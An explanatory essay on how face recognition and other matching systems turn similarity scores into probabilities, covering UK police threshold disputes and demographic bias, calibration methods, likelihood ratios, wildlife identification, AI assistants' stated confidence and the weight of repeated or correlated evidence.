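| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

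At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger 9.9% of the time, about a hundred times the rate for white women. The 9.9% comes from only 60 women, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15%, but even 5% would be far above the rate for white women. The rate for Asian people was 4.0%, and people under 42 had far more false positives than older people.

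A modest difference in scores produces these large ratios. White women reach a false positive rate of about 10% at a threshold of roughly 0.71, so the best-matching stranger scores about 0.09 higher for Black women than for white women. High scores between strangers become rarer very quickly as the threshold rises, so a shift of 0.09 puts many times more strangers above a high threshold. A score of 0.82 is therefore weaker evidence if the probe shows a Black woman than if it shows a white woman.

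Unbalanced training data are one likely cause. A network trained on few faces from some group learns less about how to tell them apart, so it gives them similar vectors. The Federation of American Scientists warns that balancing the data reduces differences between groups but may not remove them, and that researchers don't yet know which features of appearance matter.

False matches harm people in the gallery, who may become suspects, not the unknown person in the picture. The testers estimated who would be falsely matched if the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in the data they used but would be 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the false top candidates. These estimates assume the test's evenly mixed gallery, but the real one has a different mix.

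Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives in the test, but the program then missed 17% of the enrolled Black men and only 1% of the enrolled Asian men.

### The dispute over the police threshold

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that British police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, but it reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a report by the police inspectorate, dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024.

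The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) claims that the program finds over 99% of enrolled people at the setting the police use. In the table above, the program reaches 99% only at 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range, where the differences between groups are large.

Whether the police were right to go back to the lower threshold depends on how many correct matches the higher one removed. If their pictures were as good as the testers', even a move from 0.80 to 0.90 would have removed only about 7% of the correct matches, so nearly all the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong people. The tests on degraded faces suggest that with blurred pictures from security cameras, a higher threshold also removes many correct matches. The inspectors found that both false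 and successful matches fell. The police could settle the matter by following up a random sample of the leads that only the lower threshold returned and counting how many were right.

The lower threshold is riskier in practice than the test suggests because the real database holds about 19 million photographs, more than a hundred times as many as the test gallery. If all comparisons were independent, the gallery-size formula would raise the false positive rate at 0.80 from 2.7% to about 94%. The actual rate must be lower, because only 56% of police searches returned any match, right or wrong. Poor pictures tend to get lower scores, and false matches cluster on certain faces, so the formula overestimates the rate. But a search with a picture as clear as those in the test should still return a stranger more than 2.7% of the time.

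The Home Office notes that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every possible match, and that police must find other evidence before they act. The inspectors found that investigators did not always do so. The inspectors could not establish whether the program's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Alvi Choudhury, a man of Asian appearance, spent nearly ten hours in custody after a false match. His solicitor, Iain Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that his age and ethnicity made the error more likely. That is plausible, but group error rates can't show why the software returned him in particular.

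Newer programs may make the choice easier. The police use a version from 2020, which its maker, Cognitec, has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has chosen a program from Idemia to replace it, and the Home Office says tests of the new program found settings with no significant differences between groups.

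### Pictures made to match

Error rates from ordinary tests don't apply when somebody chooses or alters a picture to cause a match. For example, a passport photograph can blend the faces of two people. The blend's vector lies between theirs, so it can score high against both. Suppose the two people's vectors have a cosine of 0.20, an angle of about 78 degrees. A vector halfway between them is 39 degrees from each and has a cosine of 0.77 with both. If the border gate's threshold is 0.60, either person can use the passport.

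*The Magic Passport* (2014), by Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni, described this attack and found that commercial face recognition programs matched a photograph blended from two people's faces to both of them. The program is working correctly when it gives a high score, because the photograph does resemble the traveller. The mistake happened earlier, when an official accepted the blend as a photograph of one person.

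The same can happen with image files. Perceptual hashes are so short that many different pictures must share each one. Two unrelated pictures very rarely share a hash by chance, but that doesn't protect against deliberate matches. Someone with a copy of the hashing program can alter a harmless picture little by little until its hash equals a stored one. In 2021, a developer extracted Apple's NeuralHash program from its phone software, and within days other people published pairs of plainly different pictures with identical hashes. A difference of zero bits is the closest match such a system can report, but these matches were wrong.

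### A correct match that answers the wrong question

Police can arrest the wrong man even when the software's match is correct. A sex offender used a Jacksonville man's Facebook photographs on a dating app, and the software correctly identified the man in them. The police charged him with soliciting a child online, and a court ordered him to live apart from his own children. The case cost him $45,000, according to Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

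For the match to justify the arrest, the man the police found had to be the man in the pictures, and the man in the pictures had to be the person who sent them. The face search was evidence only for the first of these. Suppose the match was 99.9% certain and 60% of people who commit this offence use their own photographs (an invented figure). The probability that the matched man sent the pictures is then 0.999 × 0.60, or about 60%, and even a perfect face recognition program would not raise it above 60%.

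Webster-Bass (2026) writes in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* that the lead officer relied on the software "instead of fully investigating the crime". Prosecutors did not add her to their list of police officers whose court testimony may not be credible. Their spokesman said officers generally go on the list for offences such as dishonesty, not for mistakes.

A face search can also match a man correctly but lead the police to the wrong person, if he gave someone else's name when they photographed him. In Jacksonville, another face search or a careful examiner would probably have confirmed the match, because it was correct. The police could have learned who sent the pictures from records of who had opened the dating account, and from where.

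## Can a match score be turned into a trustworthy probability?

Anyone who knows the outcomes of enough earlier matches can turn a score into a probability. If investigators have checked 200 matches that scored about 93, and 150 were right, the next match with that score from the same kind of search has about a 75% chance of being right. A system is *calibrated* if the probabilities it reports agree with such counts, so that 80% of the matches it reports at 80% are right, and likewise for every other percentage.

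### Measuring the calibration error

Suppose a program reports ten matches, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the police later find out which were right:

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.82 | 0.90 | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 0.10 |
| 0.68, 0.64, 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 | 0.60 | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 0.20 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the matches:

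expected calibration error = (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.15

The program is overconfident in both groups, but the measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If four of the lower five matches had been right, the measure would still be 0.15, although the program would have been underconfident about those five. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports a signed version, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

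Ten matches are far too few to test calibration. Five matches with an average confidence of 0.90 can be 80% or 100% correct but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated program would show a calibration error on them.

Six of the ten matches were right, so a program that gave every match a probability of 60% would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help the police choose which matches to follow up. The *Brier score* penalises this fault as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right match and 0 for a wrong one. Giving every match 60% produces a Brier score of 0.24, while giving 100% to the six right matches and 0% to the others produces 0, the best possible score.

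### Three ways to correct a score

The usual corrections adjust the recognition program's output without changing the program itself. Two of them work with log odds. A confidence of p has log odds of z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log odds back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log odds by one number, T:

corrected probability = σ(z/T)

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. No value of T can move a probability across 0.5, so temperature scaling can't lower the bottom five matches from 0.60 to the 0.40 they should have.

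*Platt scaling*, also called logistic scaling, adds a second number, b:

corrected probability = σ(z/T + b)

With T = 1 and b = −0.81, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.60 becomes 0.40, the values needed to fit the ten matches. Adding b multiplies the odds by a constant, here 4/9. If a program's scores don't lie between 0 and 1, the same method works on the raw score s, with σ(as + c) as the probability.

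An analyst estimates T and b from matches already known to be right or wrong, preferably ones that weren't used to train the program, by choosing the values that make those outcomes most probable. A small sample can be enough because there are only one or two numbers to estimate. Schwinger and colleagues found that ten minutes of labelled recordings significantly improved the calibration of bird-sound classifiers.

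*Isotonic regression* assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that a higher score never means a lower probability. The analyst sorts the labelled matches by score, divides them into small groups and calculates the share that were right in each. Wherever a higher-scoring group did worse than the one below it, the method merges the two. For example, if three neighbouring groups of equal size were right 40%, 80% and 70% of the time, the corrected probabilities are 40%, 75% and 75%. Each step of the curve depends only on the matches near it, so the method needs more data than Platt scaling. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that Platt scaling did better with a few hundred labelled cases, and that isotonic regression matched or beat it with about a thousand or more.

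None of these methods moves a lower-scoring match above a higher-scoring one. They change what the numbers mean, but not the trade-off between missed matches and false ones.

### Reporting a likelihood ratio instead

A corrected probability includes a base rate, which is the share of right answers in the labelled data. Forensic scientists increasingly avoid including one by reporting only a likelihood ratio. They leave the base rate to the investigator or the court, who may have other evidence about the suspect.

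The National Physical Laboratory's test of the program that searches the Police National Database contains enough data for a rough calculation, in which the ratio is the second column divided by the third:

| Score | Mated searches in which the right record scored this | Non-mated searches in which the best stranger scored this | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | too large to measure |
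| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 28 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.05 |

A top score between 0.80 and 0.85 is more typical of a search for somebody who isn't in the gallery. But if the police treat all matches above 0.80 alike, the likelihood ratio is 99.0 ÷ 2.7, or about 37. If 30% of the people sought are in the gallery, a match above 0.80 is then right about 94% of the time. That average is high because most matches above 0.80 score well above 0.90. A match at 0.82 has only about a 22% chance of being right.

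The ratio also depends on which wrong matches are used for comparison. The table uses the highest-scoring stranger that each search returned. Random pairs of strangers rarely score so high, so an expert who used them instead would get a much larger ratio.

To judge a system that reports likelihood ratios (LR), researchers often use the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person comparisons + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person comparisons]

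A perfect system has a cost of 0. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a cost of 1. A cost above 1 means the ratios are misleading, as *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* points out, and users would do better to ignore them.

Confident errors raise the cost steeply. Suppose a system compares four pairs of pictures, two of which show the same person. It gives a ratio of 100 to both same-person pairs and 1/100 to one different-person pair, but wrongly gives 100 to the other. The cost is 1.68, so this one error makes the system worse than one that gives every pair a ratio of 1, which has a cost of 1. If the wrong ratio had been 2, the cost would have been 0.41.

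Analysts can also work out how much of the cost comes from poor calibration and how much from poor separation of right from wrong matches. They apply isotonic regression to the test results, which gives the best calibration possible in hindsight, and recalculate the cost. The reduction is due to poor calibration, and the remaining cost is due to poor separation.

It is harder to say which log likelihood ratio costs between 0 and 1 are good. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) collected values for face comparison that range from 0.12 to 1.66, even though they took only the best system for each dataset. They suspect the differences have more to do with the datasets than with the methods, and they recommend shared test sets. They also question whether a court should accept a measure that treats wrongly supporting guilt and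 wrongly supporting innocence as equally bad.

### Correcting for the kind of face as well as the score

A correction based on the score alone gives the same probability to every pair of faces with that score. In one test in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026), such a correction overstated the probability that matches between Asian faces were right and understated it for matches between white faces.

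Their method also uses the position of the pair among the network's vectors. It takes the midpoint m between the two faces' vectors, which shows what kind of face the pair has, and fits a logistic regression to the midpoint and the cosine similarity s:

probability = σ(w·m + cs + d)

Here w holds one weight for each number in m, and w·m is the sum of the products. Suppose a similarity of 0.55 gives log odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, before accounting for the midpoint. In a region where strangers tend to score high, w·m might be −1, which lowers the probability to 50%, while in a region where they rarely do, it might be +1, which raises the probability to 88%. Neither fitting the regression nor using it requires labeling the faces by ethnicity.

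Brown and Russell call this version AC-Linear. AC-Density starts from Platt scaling and adds a correction that also depends on how far the midpoint lies from its 20 nearest neighbours in the calibration data. AC-MLP replaces the regression with a small neural network.

The tests used three sets of face pairs: RFW, with 24,000 pairs from four ethnic groups; BFW, with hundreds of thousands of pairs labelled by ethnicity and gender; and LFW, with 6,000 pairs. Three recognition networks were run on each set, giving nine main settings. The main comparison was with FairCal, an earlier method that sorts faces into 100 clusters and calibrates each cluster separately.

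The clearest gains were for the group on which each network performed worst. Brown and Russell measured how often a random same-person pair from that group scored higher than a random different-person pair. Averaged over the nine settings, AC-Density reached 95.6% and FairCal 94.8%. With the network MagFace on RFW, the figure for Asian faces rose from 94.2% to 96.0%, cutting ranking errors by about 30%, and no other group's figure fell. AC-Linear had the best average Brier score for the worst-performing group, 0.067 against 0.073 for FairCal.

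Results at a strict threshold were mixed. This table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that each method accepted when it wrongly accepted one different-person pair in a thousand:

| Test set and network | Raw score | FairCal | AC-Linear | AC-Density | AC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, ArcFace | 61.7 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 60.7 |
| RFW, MagFace | 49.6 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| BFW, ArcFace | 87.8 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
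| LFW, ArcFace | 62.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 62.5 | 44.7 |

Results on BFW changed little. On LFW, AC-MLP did far worse than the raw score, probably because it has over 500,000 adjustable numbers and only a few thousand pairs to learn from. The LFW figures are also unreliable, because each test round had only 300 different-person pairs, which gives an expected 0.3 false acceptances at this threshold.

Much of the apparent gain on LFW may come from badly prepared pictures. With one older set of vectors, AC-Linear raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.7%. When Brown and Russell aligned the faces properly and computed new vectors, the raw score reached 98.8%, and their methods did not improve on it. On RFW, FairCal had a lower expected calibration error than AC-Linear and AC-Density, both with ArcFace and with AdaFace, the third network. Adaptive Calibration therefore looks more useful for ranking pairs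 fairly than for producing exact percentages.

### When 0.90 is no better than 0.60

In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) found that a higher score hardly made a match more likely to be right. They were checking whether people in IJB-C, a public face recognition test, also appear in WebFace42M, a training set with pictures of about two million people. They searched WebFace42M for each of 3,567 people from the test and flagged the 510 whose best match had a cosine similarity above 0.52.

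Reviewers then looked at 100 of the flagged pairs, with three more pictures from each side and no sight of the score. In 42 cases the training picture showed no usable face. Of the other 58 pairs, 40 showed the same person:

| Cosine | Pairs judged | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.55 | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 13 | 9 (69%) |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
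| 0.70 to 0.80 | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 9 | 7 (78%) |

Reading cosine scores as percentages would overstate confidence in matches at 0.90 and understate it at 0.60. Platt scaling would fit this pattern poorly, because its curve keeps rising towards 100% unless the data make it almost flat. Isotonic regression would give roughly the same probability to every match scoring above 0.55.

The samples are small. Seven right out of nine is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 94%, so the highest scores may still be considerably more reliable than the middle ones. But the result does show that a cosine of 0.90 doesn't make a match nearly certain in this collection.

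The errors may come partly from bad records in the gallery, which a similarity score can't correct for. Over a third of the 510 flags led to a training record without a discernible face, although such records make up only about 3% of the collection. Blank and badly blurred pictures seem to resemble many faces, and 30 records accounted for 184 flags.

The check also shows that a carefully chosen threshold can fail. Dai and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.52 by searching for 4,000 people from the collection with their own records hidden, and only 0.1% of searches scored higher. At that rate, they should have wrongly flagged about four people from IJB-C. If the reviewers' verdicts hold for all 510 flags, the real number was around 150. The researchers searched with up to eight pictures of each IJB-C person and kept the best score, which explains some of the excess, but eight chances each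 would account for fewer than 30 wrong flags. The test pictures may also differ from the training pictures in ways that raise the scores, or the reviewers may have rejected some true matches.

### Birdsong and salamanders

Biologists have the same problem with BirdNET, a free program that identifies over 6,000 species by sound, most of them birds. Its confidence scores look like probabilities but have no unit, and how they relate to accuracy varies by species, according to *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024).

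To convert the scores, a biologist takes a sample of BirdNET's detections of one species, listens to each and notes whether it is right. A logistic regression then links the log odds of the score to the log odds of being right, with an intercept α and a slope β. The biologist chooses the probability p that the study needs and solves for the threshold:

threshold (in log odds) = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − α)/β

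If α is 1, β is 1.2 and the required probability is 90%, the threshold is 1.0 in log odds, or a score of 0.73. *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of tropical songbirds, used 450 checked detections for each species and set its thresholds at 90% probability.

The relationship between score and probability differs widely between programs. *Circadian rhythms and the use of transfer learning* reports that a score of 0.55 meant a 95% probability that a match was correct in a version of BirdNET retrained for the crested argus, a rare Vietnamese pheasant. *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a score of 0.06 meant a 40% probability in a separate program that detects birdsong in the Doñana wetlands in Spain.

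In *Hearing to the Unseen*, every checked BirdNET detection of a coal tit that scored above 0.267 was right, while wrong detections of the short-toed treecreeper scored as high as 0.471. The paper also gives 95% thresholds of 0.247 for the coal tit and 0.335 for the treecreeper, but these look unreliable because its printed equations use 0.95 as the score and treat the resulting log odds as the threshold.

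A correction from one site may not suit another. Schwinger and colleagues tested four other bird-sound classifiers on seven sets of field recordings and found that calibration varied between sets and between species. Perch v2 was underconfident overall, while BirdMAE was mostly overconfident. A single correction for all sites worked less well because the sites differed so much. Pérez-Granados, writing for the British Ornithologists' Union, also reports large differences in BirdNET's performance between species and regions, and considers expert checks essential.

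Few experts have time to check recordings, so researchers look for ways to reduce the checking needed. *A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* uses mixed models to set thresholds for birds in Vermont. Such models can estimate many species together, so the estimate for a species with few checked recordings also draws on data from the others. *Beyond Discrimination* (2026) combines the classifier's output with an estimate of how likely the species is to live at the site, which serves as a local base rate. A faint song that resembles a rare bird's is better evidence for that bird inside its range than a thousand kilometres outside it.

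Before a match score can be turned into a probability, researchers have to decide what the score should count. Fire salamanders can be identified from photographs because each has a unique pattern of yellow spots. *Accurate automated photo-identification of Near Eastern and European fire salamanders* (Yesharim, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds up to 400 distinctive points in each picture, pairs those that correspond, and gives each pairing a confidence. The simplest score is the number of paired points, but animals with many spots get many pairings with any other animal. In one search, a wrong animal with many spots had 161 paired points and the right one had 141. When the researchers counted only pairings with a confidence of at least 0.65, the wrong animal had 21 and the right one had 72.

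They tried several scores on equal numbers of true pairs and difficult false ones, and then on the whole validation gallery of about 1.09 million pairs, of which 0.28% were true. In the small test, scores that ignore the number of pairings did slightly better than the filtered count. The whole gallery reversed that:

| Score | Right animal ranked first, whole gallery |
|---|---|
| All paired points | 95.6% |
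| Paired points with confidence of at least 0.65 | 97.7% |
| Average confidence of the paired points | 91.4% |
| Share of paired points with confidence of at least 0.65 | 88.0% |

Two different salamanders sometimes have only three or four paired points, all confident, which gives them an excellent average score. Such pairs are rare among a few thousand examples but common among a million, so a score can look trustworthy on a balanced sample and fail in a real search. But on a small held-out set, the unfiltered count ranked the right animal first in two more of 206 searches, so filtering seems to help mainly in large galleries.

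When two pictures had 55 or more confident pairings, they showed the same animal 99.1% of the time, and 77% of the pairs that truly showed the same animal had that many. The thresholds worked less well on another species, the European fire salamander. On two sets of salamander pictures, the program still ranked the right animal first in 95% and 92% of searches. But when it used its fixed thresholds to sort all the pictures into individuals, its agreement with the true grouping (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.96 to 0.89 and 0.77.

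### AI assistants that state their confidence

People can also ask an AI assistant what a picture shows and how sure it is. The assistant writes "95% sure" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and the figure need not come from any comparison of pictures. The model also internally assigns a probability to the words of its answer as it produces them, which is another measure.

A model's stated confidence can disagree with an internal measure of its confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared them in two small models on degraded images and found that the internal measure reflected errors that the stated confidence did not. In *Know What You Do Not Know* (2025), Mirko Borszukovszki, Ivo Pascal de Jong and Matias Valdenegro-Toro tested three larger models on corrupted images. The models were overconfident in most of the experiments,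 and their estimates of their own uncertainty got worse as the corruption increased.

Stated confidence also depends surprisingly little on the reasoning that comes before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this by having models describe what they saw, reason about it, and then rate their confidence in each part from 0 to 10, and by comparing the ratings when parts of the written reasoning were varied. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 64 to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share was 70 to 79%, so the ratings became slightly less sensitive to the reasoning.

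That training method comes from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which separates confidence in perception from confidence in reasoning. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, confident errors came mostly from details that the model had misperceived or invented. In other cases, the model relied on what similar pictures usually show and overlooked what was in the image. An assistant reading a blurred number plate could fail in the same way, giving a plausible but wrong character with a high confidence percentage.

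An operator should treat an assistant's percentage as a raw score and test it on pictures with known answers, of the same kind the assistant will be used to identify. Platt scaling can then adjust the scores to match the assistant's actual accuracy on average, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the assistant gives 95% to both.

### When a calibrated probability stops being right

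A change in the base rate is the easiest problem to correct. A face match with a likelihood ratio of 28 has a 92% chance of being right if 30% of the people sought are in the gallery, but only 46% if 3% are. An analyst who knows both base rates can correct for this change by subtracting 2.63 from b in Platt scaling. Probabilities calibrated on a test set need the same kind of adjustment. Half the pairs in LFW show the same person, so a calibrated 90% on that set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only one match in 100 is right, a match with that likelihood ratio has about an 8% chance of being right.

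A larger gallery or blurrier pictures are harder to correct for, because they change both the likelihood ratio itself and the best threshold. An operator then needs newly labelled matches from the changed conditions.

Calibration can also go wrong when the labelled data includes people from the network's training pictures. Face networks learn to give those people low scores against each other, so two strangers from that set rarely get a high score. Dai and colleagues tested one network on a popular set of faces that largely overlapped with its training pictures. A threshold of 0.34 seemed to be enough to limit false matches to one in a million comparisons, and the network missed 1.4% of true pairs. When they removed the overlapping people, the same limit required a threshold of 0.53, and the network missed 19.1%. A calibration based on the original set would have made matches between 0.34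 and 0.53 look much more reliable than they were.

Human labels may also be wrong. Before Yesharim and colleagues corrected their database, an early version of the salamander program seemed to rank the right animal first in 81.7% of searches. Experts then found that field researchers had registered many animals under two or more identities. With corrected labels, the same version scored 96.3%. A calibration based on the old labels would have made the program's matches look much less reliable than they were.

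A program can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose it gives 90% to 100 matches in each of two groups, and 99 are right in one group but only 81 in the other. Overall, 180 of the 200 are right, which matches the stated 90%. Adaptive Calibration is designed to prevent this without group labels, but it needs enough examples of every kind of face. When Brown and Russell kept only 5% of the African pairs in one set of calibration data, AC-Linear's Brier score for African faces worsened from 0.066 to 0.077, slightly worse than plain Platt scaling's 0.075.

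Even when the probability is right for every group, it doesn't show which matches are wrong. Among 100 matches with a well-calibrated probability of 90%, about ten are wrong, and their scores look the same as those of the other ninety. To find those ten, an investigator needs information that the score doesn't contain.

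## How much does a second match add?

A second match adds a lot of information if it would probably have failed had the first match been wrong. It adds almost nothing if whatever could have made the first match wrong is still present.

Suppose any of 1,001 people could have stolen the coat, so each person's odds of being the thief are 1 to 1,000. The police compare all of them with the still from the shop's film. Their software always matches the thief and matches an innocent person 1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 100. The thief and about ten innocent people match, so each person who matched has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being the thief.

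The police then get a picture of the thief from another camera. If errors on the two pictures are unrelated, each of the ten innocent people who matched the first picture has a 1% chance of matching the second. On average, the thief and 0.1 innocent people will match both, so the probability that somebody who matches both is the thief is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%.

Now suppose that six of the ten matched because they look like the thief. Those six also match the second picture, while the other four almost certainly don't. Somebody who matches both pictures then has only about one chance in seven, or 14%, of being the thief. Adding more pictures, even a hundred, hardly changes that, because the six look-alikes match every time.

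### When likelihood ratios multiply

Bayes' rule allows the police to multiply the prior odds by one likelihood ratio after another, but they have to work out the second ratio for people who have already matched once:

second ratio = chance that the thief matches again ÷ chance that an innocent person who matched once matches again

With unrelated errors, the second ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the two matches together have a ratio of 100 × 100 = 10,000. With six look-alikes in ten, the second ratio is 1 ÷ 0.604, or about 1.7, and the two together have a ratio of about 166. Ratios multiply unchanged only if the checks are independent *given the truth*. Two matches to the thief are expected because both pictures show him, but the second match adds less evidence if one wrong match makes another more likely.

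The safest course is to calculate one ratio for all the related evidence at once. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, recommends this and points out that related evidence can also be stronger together than apart. If one witness tells an odd story that clears the defendant, the court may suspect he invented it. If a second witness who has never met the first tells the same story, invention becomes unlikely, because two liars would rarely invent the same thing.

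The table shows the chance that a person who keeps matching is the thief, for different shares of false matches with a lasting cause:

| False matches with a lasting cause | Two matches | Three matches | Any number of matches, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% | close to 100% |
| 1% | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| All | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If only one false match in a hundred has a cause that persists across repeats, any number of repeats provides no more evidence than two independent matches.

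The police can learn much more from a second check that fails to match than from one that matches. Suppose the software misses the real thief on one new picture in twenty. If 60% of false matches have a lasting cause, an innocent person who matched once fails to match again about 40% of the time, eight times as often as the thief. A second match raises the probability that the person is the thief from 9% to 14%, but a failure to match lowers it to about 1%.

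Which causes of error remain in a second match depends on what the police change. Running the same still through the same program again produces the same score, so it adds nothing. Another frame from the film may get rid of a blink or a passing shadow, but it has the same lighting and camera angle. A picture from another day removes those too, but a look-alike could still match. A fingerprint from the coat rail would separate the thief even from an identical twin. But if the police stored both the fingerprint and the photograph under the wrong name, both matches will give that name.

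### Several copies of the morning paper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who isn't sure he remembers when his train leaves, so he calls to mind a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein argues that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", so the remembered page can't confirm the first memory unless the man can test the page itself. He compares this to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that the news in it is true.

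Checking a face match against a second frame of the same film is like checking a newspaper story against a second copy of the same paper. The second copy can reveal a smudge or a misprint in the first, but not an error that was there before the copies were made. A different newspaper is a better check, unless both papers took the story from the same news agency.

### Too many witnesses who agree

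In the example of the coat, lasting causes stop further matches from helping, but they can also make further matches weaken the case against the suspect. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect for identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a row of people. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

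If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, their figures give these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks him:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

The probability of guilt never reaches 95%. Witnesses at a fair parade fail to recognise a guilty man about half the time, so all thirteen are very unlikely to identify him. Such agreement is much more likely at a biased parade, where the witnesses' choices don't depend on whether he is guilty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a man accused of a capital crime if they all found him guilty.

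In the model, a parade is either fair for every witness or badly biased for every witness. The police might instead run it properly for some witnesses and badly for others, which would make agreement more informative. And if witnesses at a biased parade still picked guilty men slightly more often than innocent ones, the probability of guilt would fall at first but eventually rise again as more witnesses agreed.

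The drop doesn't occur in the coat example, because the thief always matches and a long run of matches is what we would expect from him, but it can occur with real film. If a program normally recognises the right man in half the frames, a record that matches all fifty, including those too blurred to show a face, is probably a bad record, like the blank and blurred ones that Dai and colleagues found.

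### Is a different source always better?

The natural remedy for shared errors is a second source of a different kind. According to what philosophers of science call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, results from independent sources confirm a hypothesis more strongly than repeated results from one source, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

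They imagined a scientist who doesn't know whether an instrument works. With probability r it is reliable, and its reports are always right. Otherwise it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth, as if it were spinning a wheel each time. The scientist can get two positive reports from one such instrument or one from each of two. In the simplest case, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, the likelihood ratios are:

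one instrument, two reports: (r + (1 − r)a²) ÷ ((1 − r)a²)

two instruments, one report each: ((r + (1 − r)a) ÷ ((1 − r)a))²

Suppose an instrument is reliable with probability r, and a broken one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. If r is 0.2 and a is 0.1, two positive reports from one instrument give a likelihood ratio of 26, while one positive report from each of two instruments gives only 12.25. A broken instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 1% of the time, so two from the same instrument suggest that it works, and a working instrument's reports are correct. Two instruments are better only if 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than zero, which is the case when the instruments are probably reliable or when a broken one gives mostly positive reports.

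The result depends on how a broken instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replaced the random instrument with one that has a systematic bias. Suppose that a broken instrument has a 10% chance of being stuck on "positive" and is otherwise stuck on "negative". A second report from it then adds nothing:

| Behaviour of a broken instrument | Two reports from one instrument | One report from each of two |
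|---|---|---|
| Random on every use | 26 | 12.25 |
| Stuck | 3.5 | 12.25 |

When sources are biased, fully independent ones again confirm a claim more strongly than fully dependent ones. But Claveau found that when sources are only partly independent, a little more independence does not always strengthen confirmation.

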